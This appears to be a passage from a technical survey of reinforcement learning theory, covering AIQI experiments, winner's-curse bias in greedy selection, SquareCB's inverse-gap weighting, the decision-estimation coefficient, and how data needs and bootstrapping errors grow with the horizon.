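Random exploration also makes learning slow. In a talk on AIQI, Kim and Lee suggest Thompson sampling as a possible improvement. A Thompson sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it explores what is still uncertain. They also suggest replacing complete returns with bootstrapping, which might help AIQI learn from other policies' data.

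### Experiments on small tasks

Kim and Lee tested AIQI-CTW, a version of AIQI that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces the mixtures of all return-predictors with context tree weighting (CTW), a fast method of Bayesian prediction for sequences of bits. CTW predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, averaging over many rules for how many of those bits to use. AIQI-CTW encodes actions, observations, rewards and returns as blocks of bits, and uses one CTW model in place of each of the $N$ mixtures.

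It was compared with MC-AIXI-CTW, a 2011 approximation of AIXI that models the environment with CTW and then plans with Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

They compared the two on three tasks. The first is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The second is Kuhn poker, a two-player betting game with a three-card deck, in which good play involves bluffing. In the third, the agent has to find its way to a goal on a 4-by-4 grid.

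| | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of both agents | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Return levels in AIQI-CTW | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Maximum CTW context, in bits | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| Simulations per decision in MC-AIXI-CTW | 200 | 200 | 40 |

Kim and Lee ran each experiment with eight random seeds and plotted a moving average of the reward against wall-clock time. By this measure, AIQI-CTW had the advantage in all three tasks. It doesn't search, so it needs much less time for each decision.

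The result concerns computation rather than data. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps, but Kim and Lee limited MC-AIXI-CTW to 10,000 to keep the running time manageable. For the same reason, they used fewer simulations in the grid task, where the horizon is longest and planning is hardest. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computing time.

The exploration settings make the curves harder to compare. Both agents began with almost entirely random actions and explored less with every step. AIQI-CTW took about 46,000 steps to reach its permanent exploration rate of 1 per cent. MC-AIXI-CTW's exploration rate was still about 95 per cent in rock-paper-scissors and 60 per cent in the other tasks at the end of its 5,000-step learning period, so its average reward during that period reflects mostly random play.

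The experiments also do not test the theorem. Kim and Lee set $N$ equal to $H$, since they regard the extra steps as a device for the proof. More importantly, a CTW model conditions on a limited number of recent bits, while a learning agent's policy depends on everything it has learned since the start. The true distribution of returns is therefore unlikely to be among the model's hypotheses, so the agent probably lacks the grain of truth that the proof requires.

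## What does choosing the highest prediction do to prediction errors?

AIQI's guarantee counts prediction errors twice, because the agent can underestimate the best action and overestimate the one it takes. This happens even in a single decision, where the agent acts once and receives one reward. The return is then just that reward, and the horizon plays no part. Let $f(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ and $\hat f(a)$ its prediction. If $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ the action with the highest prediction, the greedy choice loses

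$$f(a^*) - f(\hat a) = \big[f(a^*) - \hat f(a^*)\big] + \big[\hat f(a^*) - \hat f(\hat a)\big] + \big[\hat f(\hat a) - f(\hat a)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat a$ has the highest prediction. If every prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the other two brackets are each at most $\varepsilon$, so the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best action is worth 0.70 and another is worth 0.61. The agent may predict 0.65 for the best action and 0.66 for the other, in which case it chooses the other and loses 0.09. If the two values were more than 0.10 apart, it would always choose correctly between them.

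Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that the same argument applies to a purely greedy agent, which can still do badly forever. The bound holds, but the agent may never get accurate predictions for all of its actions.

### Errors on rare actions

A predictor with a low average error can still be badly wrong about a rare action, as in the two-step example. Suppose one action makes up 0.0025 of the log. If the predictor is wrong by 0.2 on that action and exact on all others, its mean squared error is $0.0025 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0001$. The greedy choice can then lose almost 0.2, either by taking the rare action when it is overrated or by passing it over when it is underrated. An error of 0.01 on every action would give the same mean squared error, but the greedy choice could lose at most 0.02.

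Let $p(a)$ be the share of action $a$ in the log. A mean squared error of $m$ allows an error of up to $\sqrt{m/p(a)}$ on that action, and the greedy choice loses at most

$$\sqrt{m\left(\frac{1}{p(a^*)} + \frac{1}{p(\hat a)}\right)}$$

if the two actions differ. With ten equally common actions and $m = 0.0001$, this is about 0.045. For a single decision, coverage therefore means that the log must contain enough examples of the best action and of any action that might wrongly look best.

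A better selection rule can't fully make up for poor coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a language model that proposes answers and a reward model that scores them. They measure coverage by $C = 1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the best answer under the language model, so a high $C$ means poor coverage. They prove that every selection method, however much computation it uses, loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,m}$ in some cases. With $C = 400$ and $m = 0.0001$, this loss is at least 0.05.

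The selection rule can still make prediction errors more harmful. Best-of-N, a common method, samples $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. Best-of-N then returns such an answer about 1 per cent of the time for $N = 10$ and 63 per cent of the time for $N = 1{,}000$. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers stayed high.

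They propose a pessimistic alternative, which limits how far the final choice can depart from the language model's own distribution of answers. They prove that its performance is the best possible in their setting, up to constant factors, and doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. Pessimism makes sense when an agent can't collect more data, because the agent can't check whether a high prediction for a rare action is correct.

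### Why the chosen action tends to be overrated

Even when the data cover all actions equally, choosing the highest prediction favours overestimates. Suppose all actions have the same true value, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of 10 predictions then exceeds the true value by about $1.54\sigma$ on average, and the highest of 100 by about $2.51\sigma$.

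The agent loses nothing in this case, since all actions are equally good. It does lose if the overrated actions are worse than one it knows well. Suppose the agent knows that one action is worth 0.5. It has hardly tried 100 others, each worth 0.4, and predicts their values with $\sigma = 0.1$. The highest of these predictions is about 0.65 on average, so the agent almost always picks one of the worse actions. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection bias in randomised experiments, defines the size of this error in three ways. One is the prediction minus the chosen action's true value, which is 0.25 here. Another is the prediction minus the best action's true value, which is 0.15. The agent loses the difference, 0.10, by choosing the wrong action.

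This bias has several names. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces "winner's curse" to auctions, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize, and also lists "post-decision surprise" and "optimizer's curse". In reinforcement learning, the bias can spread from one step to another when a bootstrapping method includes the highest prediction at the next step, and therefore its overestimate, in a label. Complete observed returns avoid this because they contain only rewards the agent received.

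A common safeguard is to choose the policy with one model and estimate how good it is with a second model trained on separate data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this isn't enough. Separate data remove the random errors that the two models would otherwise share, but the models can still have the same bias. For example, many learning methods pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce, so both models may rate a harmful but rarely used option as harmless. The bias can remain even if the options in the log were assigned at random and the models are accurate on new data from the log.

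Bastani and colleagues tested this on matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated data in which no assignment could do better than a random one. When they applied a published method to these data, they still got estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent, similar to the 22 to 75 per cent claimed for real data in earlier studies. This doesn't prove that the claimed gains were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the groups behind the earlier studies developed estimates that don't rely on a predictive model, to establish the gains rigorously.

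Such estimates use only the logged cases in which the old decision matches the new policy's choice. If the log assigned people to ten cities at random, about a tenth of the cases match, and their average outcome is an unbiased estimate for the new policy. The estimate is noisy because it ignores the other nine tenths. It also requires data that wasn't used to choose the policy.

### When a greedy agent stops learning

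An agent that keeps acting can correct its overestimates. It takes the overrated action, receives less than it predicted and lowers the prediction. It doesn't correct its underestimates this way, because it doesn't take the underrated actions.

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each once, then always takes the action with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.4, the second action gives 0 on its first trial, and the agent never tries it again. From then on, the agent gets 0.1 less per step than the second action would give on average, so this possibility alone lowers the expected reward by 0.04 per step.

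A run of bad luck after a good start has the same effect. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the second action, the probability that it eventually abandons that action is two thirds, and the expected long-run loss of reward rises to about 0.067 per step. After abandoning it, the agent predicts 0.5 for the action it takes and receives 0.5 every time, so its prediction error on new data is zero and does not reveal the problem.

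Foster and Rakhlin give a similar example and blame partial feedback, meaning the agent sees only the reward of the action it took. If it also saw the reward the other action would have given, the greedy choice would soon be right.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, show exactly when a greedy agent gets stuck. A bandit problem is a series of single decisions with partial feedback, and the agent may know something about how the rewards are related. In the example, suppose the agent considers it possible that the second action is worth only 0.3. They call this possibility a decoy because the first action would be best if it were true, and taking the first action gives the same rewards whether or not it is true. They prove that with a finite set of possibilities, a greedy agent that starts with one trial of each action has a positive chance of getting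 stuck forever if there is a decoy. If there is none, its average loss per step goes to zero.

If the agent knew that the two expected rewards add up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because once it learned that the first action is worth 0.5, it could infer that the second is worth 0.6. Slivkins and colleagues stress that the greedy agent succeeds on such problems only because they are easy, and that any reasonable algorithm would also succeed.

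Decoys are common when the agent faces the same decision every time. They can disappear when the situation varies, because an action that looks bad in one situation may look best in another, where the agent tries it and learns about it. The greedy agent succeeds if reward functions are linear and situations are sufficiently diverse. If the reward function only has to vary smoothly from one situation to the next, the agent can get stuck in almost every problem. This may help explain why, in large experiments, greedy agents have worked well in some settings and badly in others.

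### Exploring according to the predicted loss

Random picks prevent an agent from getting stuck, but they waste many steps on clearly bad actions. A high exploration rate reduces reward, while a low one keeps the agent's predictions poor for longer. With the best fixed rate, the total loss over $T$ decisions grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$.

An alternative is to add a margin for uncertainty to each prediction and choose the action with the highest total. This works well for small sets of actions and for linear reward functions. But it requires a reliable margin, which ordinary regression doesn't supply, and it can fail with more general predictors.

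Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, need only the predictions themselves. Their algorithm, SquareCB, uses a rule that Abe and Long had proposed for linear predictors in 1999. The rule is inverse-gap weighting, and in the form given in the 2023 monograph it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda + 2\kappa\big(\hat f(\hat a) - \hat f(a)\big)}.$$

The bracket is the gap between the highest prediction and the prediction for $a$. The parameter $\kappa$ controls how strongly the agent prefers high predictions, and $\lambda$ is a number between 1 and $A$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\kappa = 0$, all actions are equally likely, and as $\kappa$ grows the rule approaches the greedy choice.

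The table compares this rule, with $\kappa = 50$, to picking actions at random on 12.9 per cent of steps. The predicted loss in reward is the probability of an action multiplied by its gap.

| Prediction | Inverse-gap probability | Predicted cost | Probability with random picks | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78.9% | 0 | 90.4% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 16.0% | 0.0080 | 3.2% | 0.0016 |
| 0.30 | 3.2% | 0.0096 | 3.2% | 0.0096 |
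| 0.10 | 2.0% | 0.0098 | 3.2% | 0.0161 |

Both methods lose a total of about 0.027 in predicted value per step. Inverse-gap weighting loses less of it on the worst action and tries the close competitor five times as often. No action can contribute more than $1/(2\kappa)$ to the loss, because an action's probability falls as its gap grows.

These costs assume that the predictions are right. Foster and Rakhlin prove that for any predictions, right or wrong, the rule satisfies

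$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[f(a^*) - f(a)\big] \le \frac{A}{\kappa} + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\Big[\big(\hat f(a) - f(a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The left side is the expected loss of one decision. The last term is the squared prediction error, averaged over the actions the agent chooses. In the stuck-agent example, this error was zero while the loss continued. Inverse-gap weighting prevents this by trying the underrated action often enough for the mistake to show up in the error, so a small error means a small loss.

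Let $E$ be the sum of these expected squared errors over $T$ decisions. Summing the inequality over those decisions and choosing $\kappa = \sqrt{AT/E}$ gives a total loss of at most $2\sqrt{ATE}$. If the agent has a finite set of candidate predictors and one of them is correct, standard methods keep $E$ at roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, however long the agent runs.

With 10 actions and $E = 10$, the bound on SquareCB's average loss per decision is 0.02 after a million decisions and 0.002 after 100 million. For the best fixed rate of random picks, the bounds are about 0.11 and 0.024. These are upper limits, so the actual losses may be much smaller. But no algorithm can guarantee that total loss grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ for such problems in general.

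The guarantee has two main conditions. The first is that the candidate predictors include the true reward function. If the closest candidate can be wrong by $\varepsilon$, *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives an extra loss per decision proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{A}$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With 100 actions, an error of 0.01 could add a loss of about 0.1 per decision.

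The second condition is that the regression stays accurate while the agent's choices change the data, which ordinary supervised learning does not guarantee. Ordinary regression is enough if the situations come from a fixed distribution and the agent keeps its selection rule fixed for long stretches, refitting between them. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) develops a general framework for algorithms that use ordinary regression this way.

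The rule needs only a list of predictions, so it works with almost any regression method. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies documented as using SquareCB or its selection rule. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) adapts SquareCB to decide which of several language models should answer a query. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends SquareCB to choosing several actions at once.

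*A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) adds a limit on costs without changing SquareCB. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses a stricter measure, in which staying below the limit in one round doesn't make up for exceeding it in another. It notes that methods that stay within the limit in every round need an action already known to be safe, as well as reliable margins of error, which a general regression method does not provide.

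### From single decisions to whole episodes

SquareCB allows the situation to change between decisions but ignores any effect of an action on later situations. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to many steps by treating a whole episode as one decision. The agent picks a policy $\pi$, follows it to the end of the episode, and observes all the states, actions and rewards.

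Applying inverse-gap weighting directly to policies would be hopeless, because there are too many of them. With 4 actions, 10 states and 5 steps there are $4^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{30}$. But policies overlap, so an episode under one policy also provides information about others. To use this information, Foster and colleagues replace the predictor of rewards with a model $\hat M$ that predicts everything the agent will observe. They then define the decision-estimation coefficient,

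$$\mathrm{dec}_\kappa(\hat M) = \min_p \max_M\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) - \kappa\, D^2\big(M(\pi), \hat M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M$ ranges over the possible environments, $f^M(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in $M$, and $\pi_M$ is the best policy for $M$. $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if $M$ and $\hat M$ predict the same distribution of observations under $\pi$, and 2 if their predictions don't overlap.

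The formula describes a game in which the agent chooses the probabilities $p$ of its policies, and an opponent then chooses the worst environment for the agent. The agent's score falls with the return it loses and rises with observations that would reveal errors in its model. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always choose probabilities for which it either loses little return or learns a lot. For single decisions with unrelated actions, inverse-gap weighting is the exact solution, and the coefficient is $(A-1)/4\kappa$ when information is measured by squared prediction error.

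The solution can be very different when actions provide information about each other. Suppose there are 1,024 ordinary actions, one of which is best, and ten more whose low rewards encode the number of the best action in binary. If these rewards contain no noise, an agent can identify the best action by trying each of the ten once. But an agent that takes only actions that might be best will never try those ten, because it knows in advance that their rewards are low, so it has to search through the ordinary actions.

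Foster and colleagues' algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, refits the model after every episode and picks its next policy using the probabilities that solve the game. Over $T$ episodes, its total loss is at most about

$$T \cdot \mathrm{dec}_\kappa + \kappa\, E_D,$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\kappa$ is now the coefficient for the worst model the agent might hold, and $E_D$ is the sum of the squared Hellinger distances between the model's predictions and the truth. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and known rewards, the coefficient is at most on the order of $H^3SA/\kappa$. In the example with $10^{30}$ policies, $H^3SA$ is only 5,000.

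Foster and colleagues also prove that if the coefficient is large, every algorithm must lose a lot of reward, whether or not it uses regression. For some problems with many steps, this lower bound on lost reward is exponential even when the optimal Q-values have a simple linear form.

The upper and lower bounds don't fully match, because only the upper bound includes a term for estimating the model. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) addressed other gaps but did not resolve this one.

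The extension also departs from the original method by requiring the agent to predict observations as well as returns. To describe agents that learn only Q-values, Foster and colleagues consider every environment consistent with those values, but their upper bounds are then generally not tight. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) improves the bounds for agents that don't estimate a full model, but describes the exact trade-off between the difficulty of estimating a model and that of making decisions as largely unsolved.

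## How does the data requirement grow with the horizon?

Foster and colleagues' bound grows with the cube of the episode length. However, it assumes that the environment has few states and that the agent models the environment and chooses policies partly for the information they provide. An agent that explores at random and learns from complete returns can need far more data, because a longer horizon makes rare rewards harder to find and every observed return noisier. Bootstrapping reduces this noise but introduces errors that accumulate over the horizon.

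### Finding the reward

Suppose an episode has 12 steps with 4 actions each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. Random play needs $4^{12}$, or about 16.8 million, episodes on average to find it, and each additional step multiplies that number by four. Until random play finds the sequence, every return in the log is 0. A predictor that always predicts 0 fits the log perfectly, but all actions then tie for the greedy choice.

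If every correct action earned its own reward, the agent could find the correct actions one step at a time and would need at most 48 episodes. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how much search is needed unless we also know where the rewards are, so Laidlaw and colleagues measure difficulty by the effective horizon instead.

### Testing many policies on the same data

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, ask how much simulated experience it takes to pick a nearly best policy from a given class. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees observations instead of the state. In supervised learning, one labelled example tests every candidate function, so choosing among $n$ candidates takes a number of examples proportional to $\log n$. In reinforcement learning, however, an episode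 tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. If each policy needed its own episodes, the number of episodes would be proportional to $n$.

Their trajectory trees let all policies share the data. Starting from the first situation, a program asks a simulator for one possible result of each action. It does the same for each of those results, and continues to depth $H$. Any deterministic policy then follows a single path through the tree, and the rewards along that path are one sample of its return. With $m$ trees, every policy has $m$ independent samples. Kearns and colleagues prove that

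$$m = O\left(\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \log\frac{n}{\delta}\right)$$

trees are enough to estimate the expected returns of all $n$ policies to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The number of trees hardly grows with the horizon, but the size of each tree does. With two actions, a tree of depth 12 takes 8,190 simulated steps.

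Their other method needs only episodes of random play from the starting point. To evaluate a policy, it averages the returns of those episodes in which random play happened to take the actions the policy would have taken. With two actions, an episode matches a given policy with probability $2^{-H}$, and the matching episodes have the same distribution as the policy's own. A sufficient number of episodes is

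$$m > 2^{H+3}\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \log\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For a million policies, 12 steps, returns between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, the formula gives 57 million episodes. For a single policy it gives 12 million, so comparing a million policies takes less than five times as many episodes as evaluating one. Adding one step doubles the number of episodes, whereas doubling the number of policies increases it by only 4 per cent.

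The results extend to infinite classes of policies, with the VC dimension replacing the number of policies in the bounds. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of histories to which the policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. It equals the number of parameters for policies that compare a weighted sum of the current observations with a threshold. The bounds don't depend on the number of states in the environment. They also cover agents that act greedily on predictions because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, restricting the possible value functions also restricts the possible greedy policies.

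These are upper bounds, and many environments need much less. Kearns and colleagues suggest building only the parts of each tree that the current policy visits, while a local search looks for a better policy. Each evaluation then takes $H$ simulated steps per tree, and the total depends on how many policies the search tries. But a local search may stop at a policy that is far from the best.

Kearns and colleagues also mention work by Ng and Jordan on simulators that take their random numbers as input. A program can draw these numbers in advance and reuse them for every policy, and the number of sets needed grows only polynomially with the horizon. However, the program still has to run the simulator for each policy it considers. In the 12-step example nothing is random, so one run per policy is enough, but the program has 16.8 million sequences to run.

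### Improving one step at a time

Blatt and Hero's *From Weighted Classification to Policy Search* uses trajectory trees to turn policy search into a series of classification problems. The policy has a separate rule for each of $T$ steps, and the algorithm improves one rule while keeping the others fixed. To improve the rule for step $t$, it follows the existing rules down each tree to that step, tries every action there, and then follows the existing rules to the end. Each tree thus supplies one situation and a return for every action. The classifier learns to pick the action with the highest return, and a wrong choice is penalized by the return it loses.

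The weights matter when no available classifier picks the better action in every situation. Suppose the two actions earn 10 and 9.9 in one situation, and 1 and 0 in another. Choosing the worse action lowers the return by 0.1 in the first situation and by 1 in the second. Blatt and Hero use these differences as weights. An earlier reduction by Langford and Zadrozny used the highest return in each situation, 10 and 1, and so would have favoured getting the first situation right. With Blatt and Hero's weights, the classifier with the lowest weighted error is the rule with the highest average return on the trees.

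The average return on the trees never falls, and the algorithm stops after finitely many updates at a policy that no change to a single step can improve. This may not be the best policy. In the two-step example, the algorithm can get stuck at a policy that starts with L and would pick the 0 after R. Switching only the first action to R lowers the return from 1 to 0. Changing only the choice after R makes no difference, because the policy never reaches it. Both have to change for the agent to get the 3.

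Blatt and Hero also propose starting from the last step and working backwards, with random actions before it. This works in the two-step example because random play often reaches the second choice. When only one sequence of 12 actions is rewarded, a search that changes one step at a time succeeds only if it starts with at most one wrong action, which is true of about one sequence in 450,000. Working backwards through a complete tree would succeed, because the tree contains the rewarded sequence, but building it takes 22.4 million simulated steps. Blatt and Hero's demonstration has two steps and two actions, and converges after three updates on 20 trees.

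### The exploration factor in AIQI's proof

AIQI has no simulator and can't restart. Its random picks may take a particular sequence of actions only very rarely, which puts an exponential factor into the proof that it becomes nearly optimal. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and an average error of at most $2\beta$ on AIQI's own histories, Kim and Lee can limit the error on the histories that another policy would produce over the next $l$ steps only to

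$$2\beta\left(\frac{\tau}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)^{-(l+1)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, $\tau = 0.001$ and $l$ goes up to 38. With 4 actions, the factor is $4{,}000^{39}$, or about $10^{140}$. In the proof, $\beta$ must fall to about $10^{-141}$ to cancel this factor. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the factor to about $10^{1799}$.

This factor is a constant in the proof, not a measurement of how much data AIQI needs or a lower bound on it. The proof allows for the case in which all 39 actions occur only by random picks. If AIQI already selects the optimal action without a random pick at most of these steps, it takes the sequence far more often. The factor doesn't affect the theorem, which guarantees only eventual success, but any time limit derived from the same argument would be astronomically large.

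### Noise in long returns

An agent that finds rewards easily may still have trouble telling which action earned them. Suppose each of 100 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up, so the return has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If two actions have expected returns that differ by 0.1, and the agent observes $n$ returns for each, the standard error of the estimated difference is

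$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 100}{n}}.$$

The agent needs 80,000 returns per action to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.05, half the gap. It then ranks the two actions correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

The noise means that a lot of data is needed, but this requirement grows much more slowly with the horizon than the data needed for search. The table shows the same examples with different numbers of steps.

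| Steps | Episodes of random play to find one sequence, with 4 actions | Returns per action to detect a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 3,200 |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 9,600 |
| 24 | 280 trillion | 19,200 |
| 100 | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ | 80,000 |

The last column grows in proportion to the horizon only because the noise is independent. If one random event at the start shifted all 100 rewards by the same amount, the variance would be 10,000 and the agent would need 8 million returns per action. The random-trajectory bound of Kearns and colleagues allows for such shared noise. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, then $V_{\max}$ equals the horizon, and the factor $(V_{\max}/\varepsilon)^2$ grows with the square of the horizon. The bound multiplies this factor by $2^{H+3}$, which comes from the search for matching actions.

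Discounting limits the noise in the return, however long the episode lasts. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and independent noise of variance 1 in each reward, the discounted sum has a variance of at most 5.3. About 4,200 returns per action are then enough to detect a gap of 0.1. But discounting also shrinks differences that appear late, which makes them harder to detect.

A simulator with fixed random numbers can do better still. If the noise doesn't depend on what the agent does, both returns contain the same noise, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

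### Saving data by bootstrapping

Suppose two actions differ by 0.1 in their immediate reward and lead to the same state. Complete returns contain the noise of the 99 steps that follow, so the agent needs 80,000 returns per action to detect the difference. A bootstrapped label replaces those 99 steps with the prediction for the next state. That prediction is the same for both actions, so any error in it cancels when the agent compares the two actions. Only one step of noise remains, so 800 labels per action are enough.

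This saving depends on treating the two next situations as the same state. AIQI's predictor takes the whole history as input, and a history never repeats, so the predictor would first have to learn which differences don't matter. Merging situations that differ in ways that do matter causes another problem. If a predictor ignores whether the agent holds a key, the value it passes back to the decision to pick up the key is an average over having the key and not having it, whereas a complete return includes any rewards the key led to.

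Fitted Q iteration applies bootstrapping to a fixed log through a series of regressions. The first regression predicts the immediate reward. Each later one trains a new predictor on the labels

$$r + \max_{a'} f_{h-1}(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the logged reward, $s'$ is the next state and $f_{h-1}$ is the previous predictor. The result, $f_h$, predicts the return over $h$ steps for an agent that chooses well after the first action. Each regression thus lengthens the horizon by one step.

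In the version of the two-step example where L gives 2 and one greedy step from random play fails, $f_1$ predicts 3 and 0 for the two options at the second choice. The second regression therefore uses 3 as the label for R, and the agent chooses R. The second regression needs no new episodes, because the maximum replaces the logged agent's next action with the best option in the log.

Suppose that, in the 12-step example, a wrong action ends the episode, and the state is the number of correct actions so far. Fitted Q iteration can then learn the whole sequence in 12 regressions from a log of 48 transitions, one for each state-action pair, even if no logged episode contains the whole sequence. But random play reaches the last of these states only about once in 4.2 million episodes. Bootstrapping makes better use of logged transitions but can't supply missing ones, so they have to come from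 another source, such as a simulator that can start in any state.

Fixed-horizon temporal difference (TD) methods learn the predictions for all horizons together. "Temporal difference" is the usual name for bootstrapping from one time step to a later one. These methods train the 10-step prediction to match the reward plus the 9-step prediction at the next state, train the 9-step prediction on the 8-step one in the same way, and so on down to the immediate reward. The return-predictor in the basic recipe already takes the horizon as an input, so one network can make all these predictions. Each logged transition supplies a label for every horizon.

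Ordinary discounted bootstrapping trains a function on its own output at the next step, so errors can feed back and grow until the predictions diverge. With a fixed horizon, every chain of labels ends at an observed reward. This prevents that feedback if each horizon has its own predictor, but a shared network can still spread errors between horizons. A 1,000-step prediction still depends on 999 shorter ones.

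### How small errors add up

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, calculate what happens to the errors along such a chain. They take a deterministic sequence of states under a fixed policy, with predictions $Q_t$ and rewards $r_t$. The residual

$$e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}$$

is the amount by which a prediction disagrees with the reward and the next prediction. The true values have no such disagreement. If the value at the end is known exactly, the error of the prediction at step $t$ is therefore the sum of all the residuals from $t$ onwards.

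Training makes each residual small, but it doesn't directly limit their sum. Suppose every residual has size 0.01. The training loss, which is the average squared residual, is then 0.0001 whatever their signs. Over 1,000 steps, the residuals add up to an error of 10 if they all have the same sign. If they are independent with mean zero, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.32.

An $n$-step target adds up $n$ observed rewards before it uses a prediction. This shortens the chain, but the rewards now depend on the logged actions. For a horizon of $H$ steps, Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start as

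$$\frac{H}{n}L + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 H^2 \bar{A}^2,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\bar{A}$ is the average return that a logged action gains or loses compared with the policy that the agent wants to evaluate. With $H = 1{,}000$ and $L = 0.0001$, one-step targets give a typical error of 0.32. If the logged actions are as good as the policy's own, 100-step targets reduce it to 0.03. If each logged action loses 0.001 on average, they raise it to about 1.

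The last term represents the problem that labels reflect what the logged agent did. For a complete return, $n = H$, and no chain of predictions remains. The formula doesn't include random rewards, so it leaves out the extra data that complete returns needed in the noise example. It also assumes that residuals at different steps are nearly unrelated. But the maximum in fitted Q iteration tends to pick overestimates, which gives errors the same sign, so they add up faster.

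### Experiments with long horizons

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data solves long tasks. They generated logs of up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual size, for four simulated robot tasks. The tasks include moving eight cubes, solving button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. None of four standard methods for learning from fixed logs solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at moving the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below full success. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

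To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Park and colleagues built a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. One of two actions moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end. Opening even a 512-state lock by random play would take on the order of $10^{154}$ attempts, but the agent didn't have to search for the reward because the logs covered all states and actions evenly. The lock is also deterministic, so noise didn't affect the comparison.

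Park and colleagues trained DQN with one-step targets and with 64-step targets. The training errors were similar, but the one-step predictions were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the end. Performance with one-step targets also fell faster as the lock became longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. They acknowledge that some untested setting might still make one-step targets work.

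On the robot tasks, switching from one-step to $n$-step targets while keeping the same network and training objective often improved both final performance and the gain from more data. But some tasks needed a different change. On the task with eight cubes, methods made no progress unless they split the policy into one part that chose a subgoal and another that chose actions to reach it.

Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines both changes. It learns the values of the logged behaviour, samples several subgoals from a model of that behaviour and picks the one with the highest predicted value. This is a single greedy step on the logged policy's Q-values, applied to subgoals instead of individual actions. Of the methods they tested, only SHARSA and a variant of it achieved a meaningful success rate on all four tasks. The two methods mastered only some of the tasks, and both assume that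 the logged behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches.

In the lock experiment by Xu and colleagues, increasing the length from 512 to 4,096 on clean data raised the one-step error about a thousandfold, while 64-step targets avoided this increase. Their formula predicts that the error grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, if the training loss stays the same, so it greatly understates the increase in one-step error. When they repeated the experiment with some of the logged actions replaced by wrong ones, the error of the 64-step targets rose sharply. In the mildest case, 88 per cent of the 64-step windows still contained no mistake.

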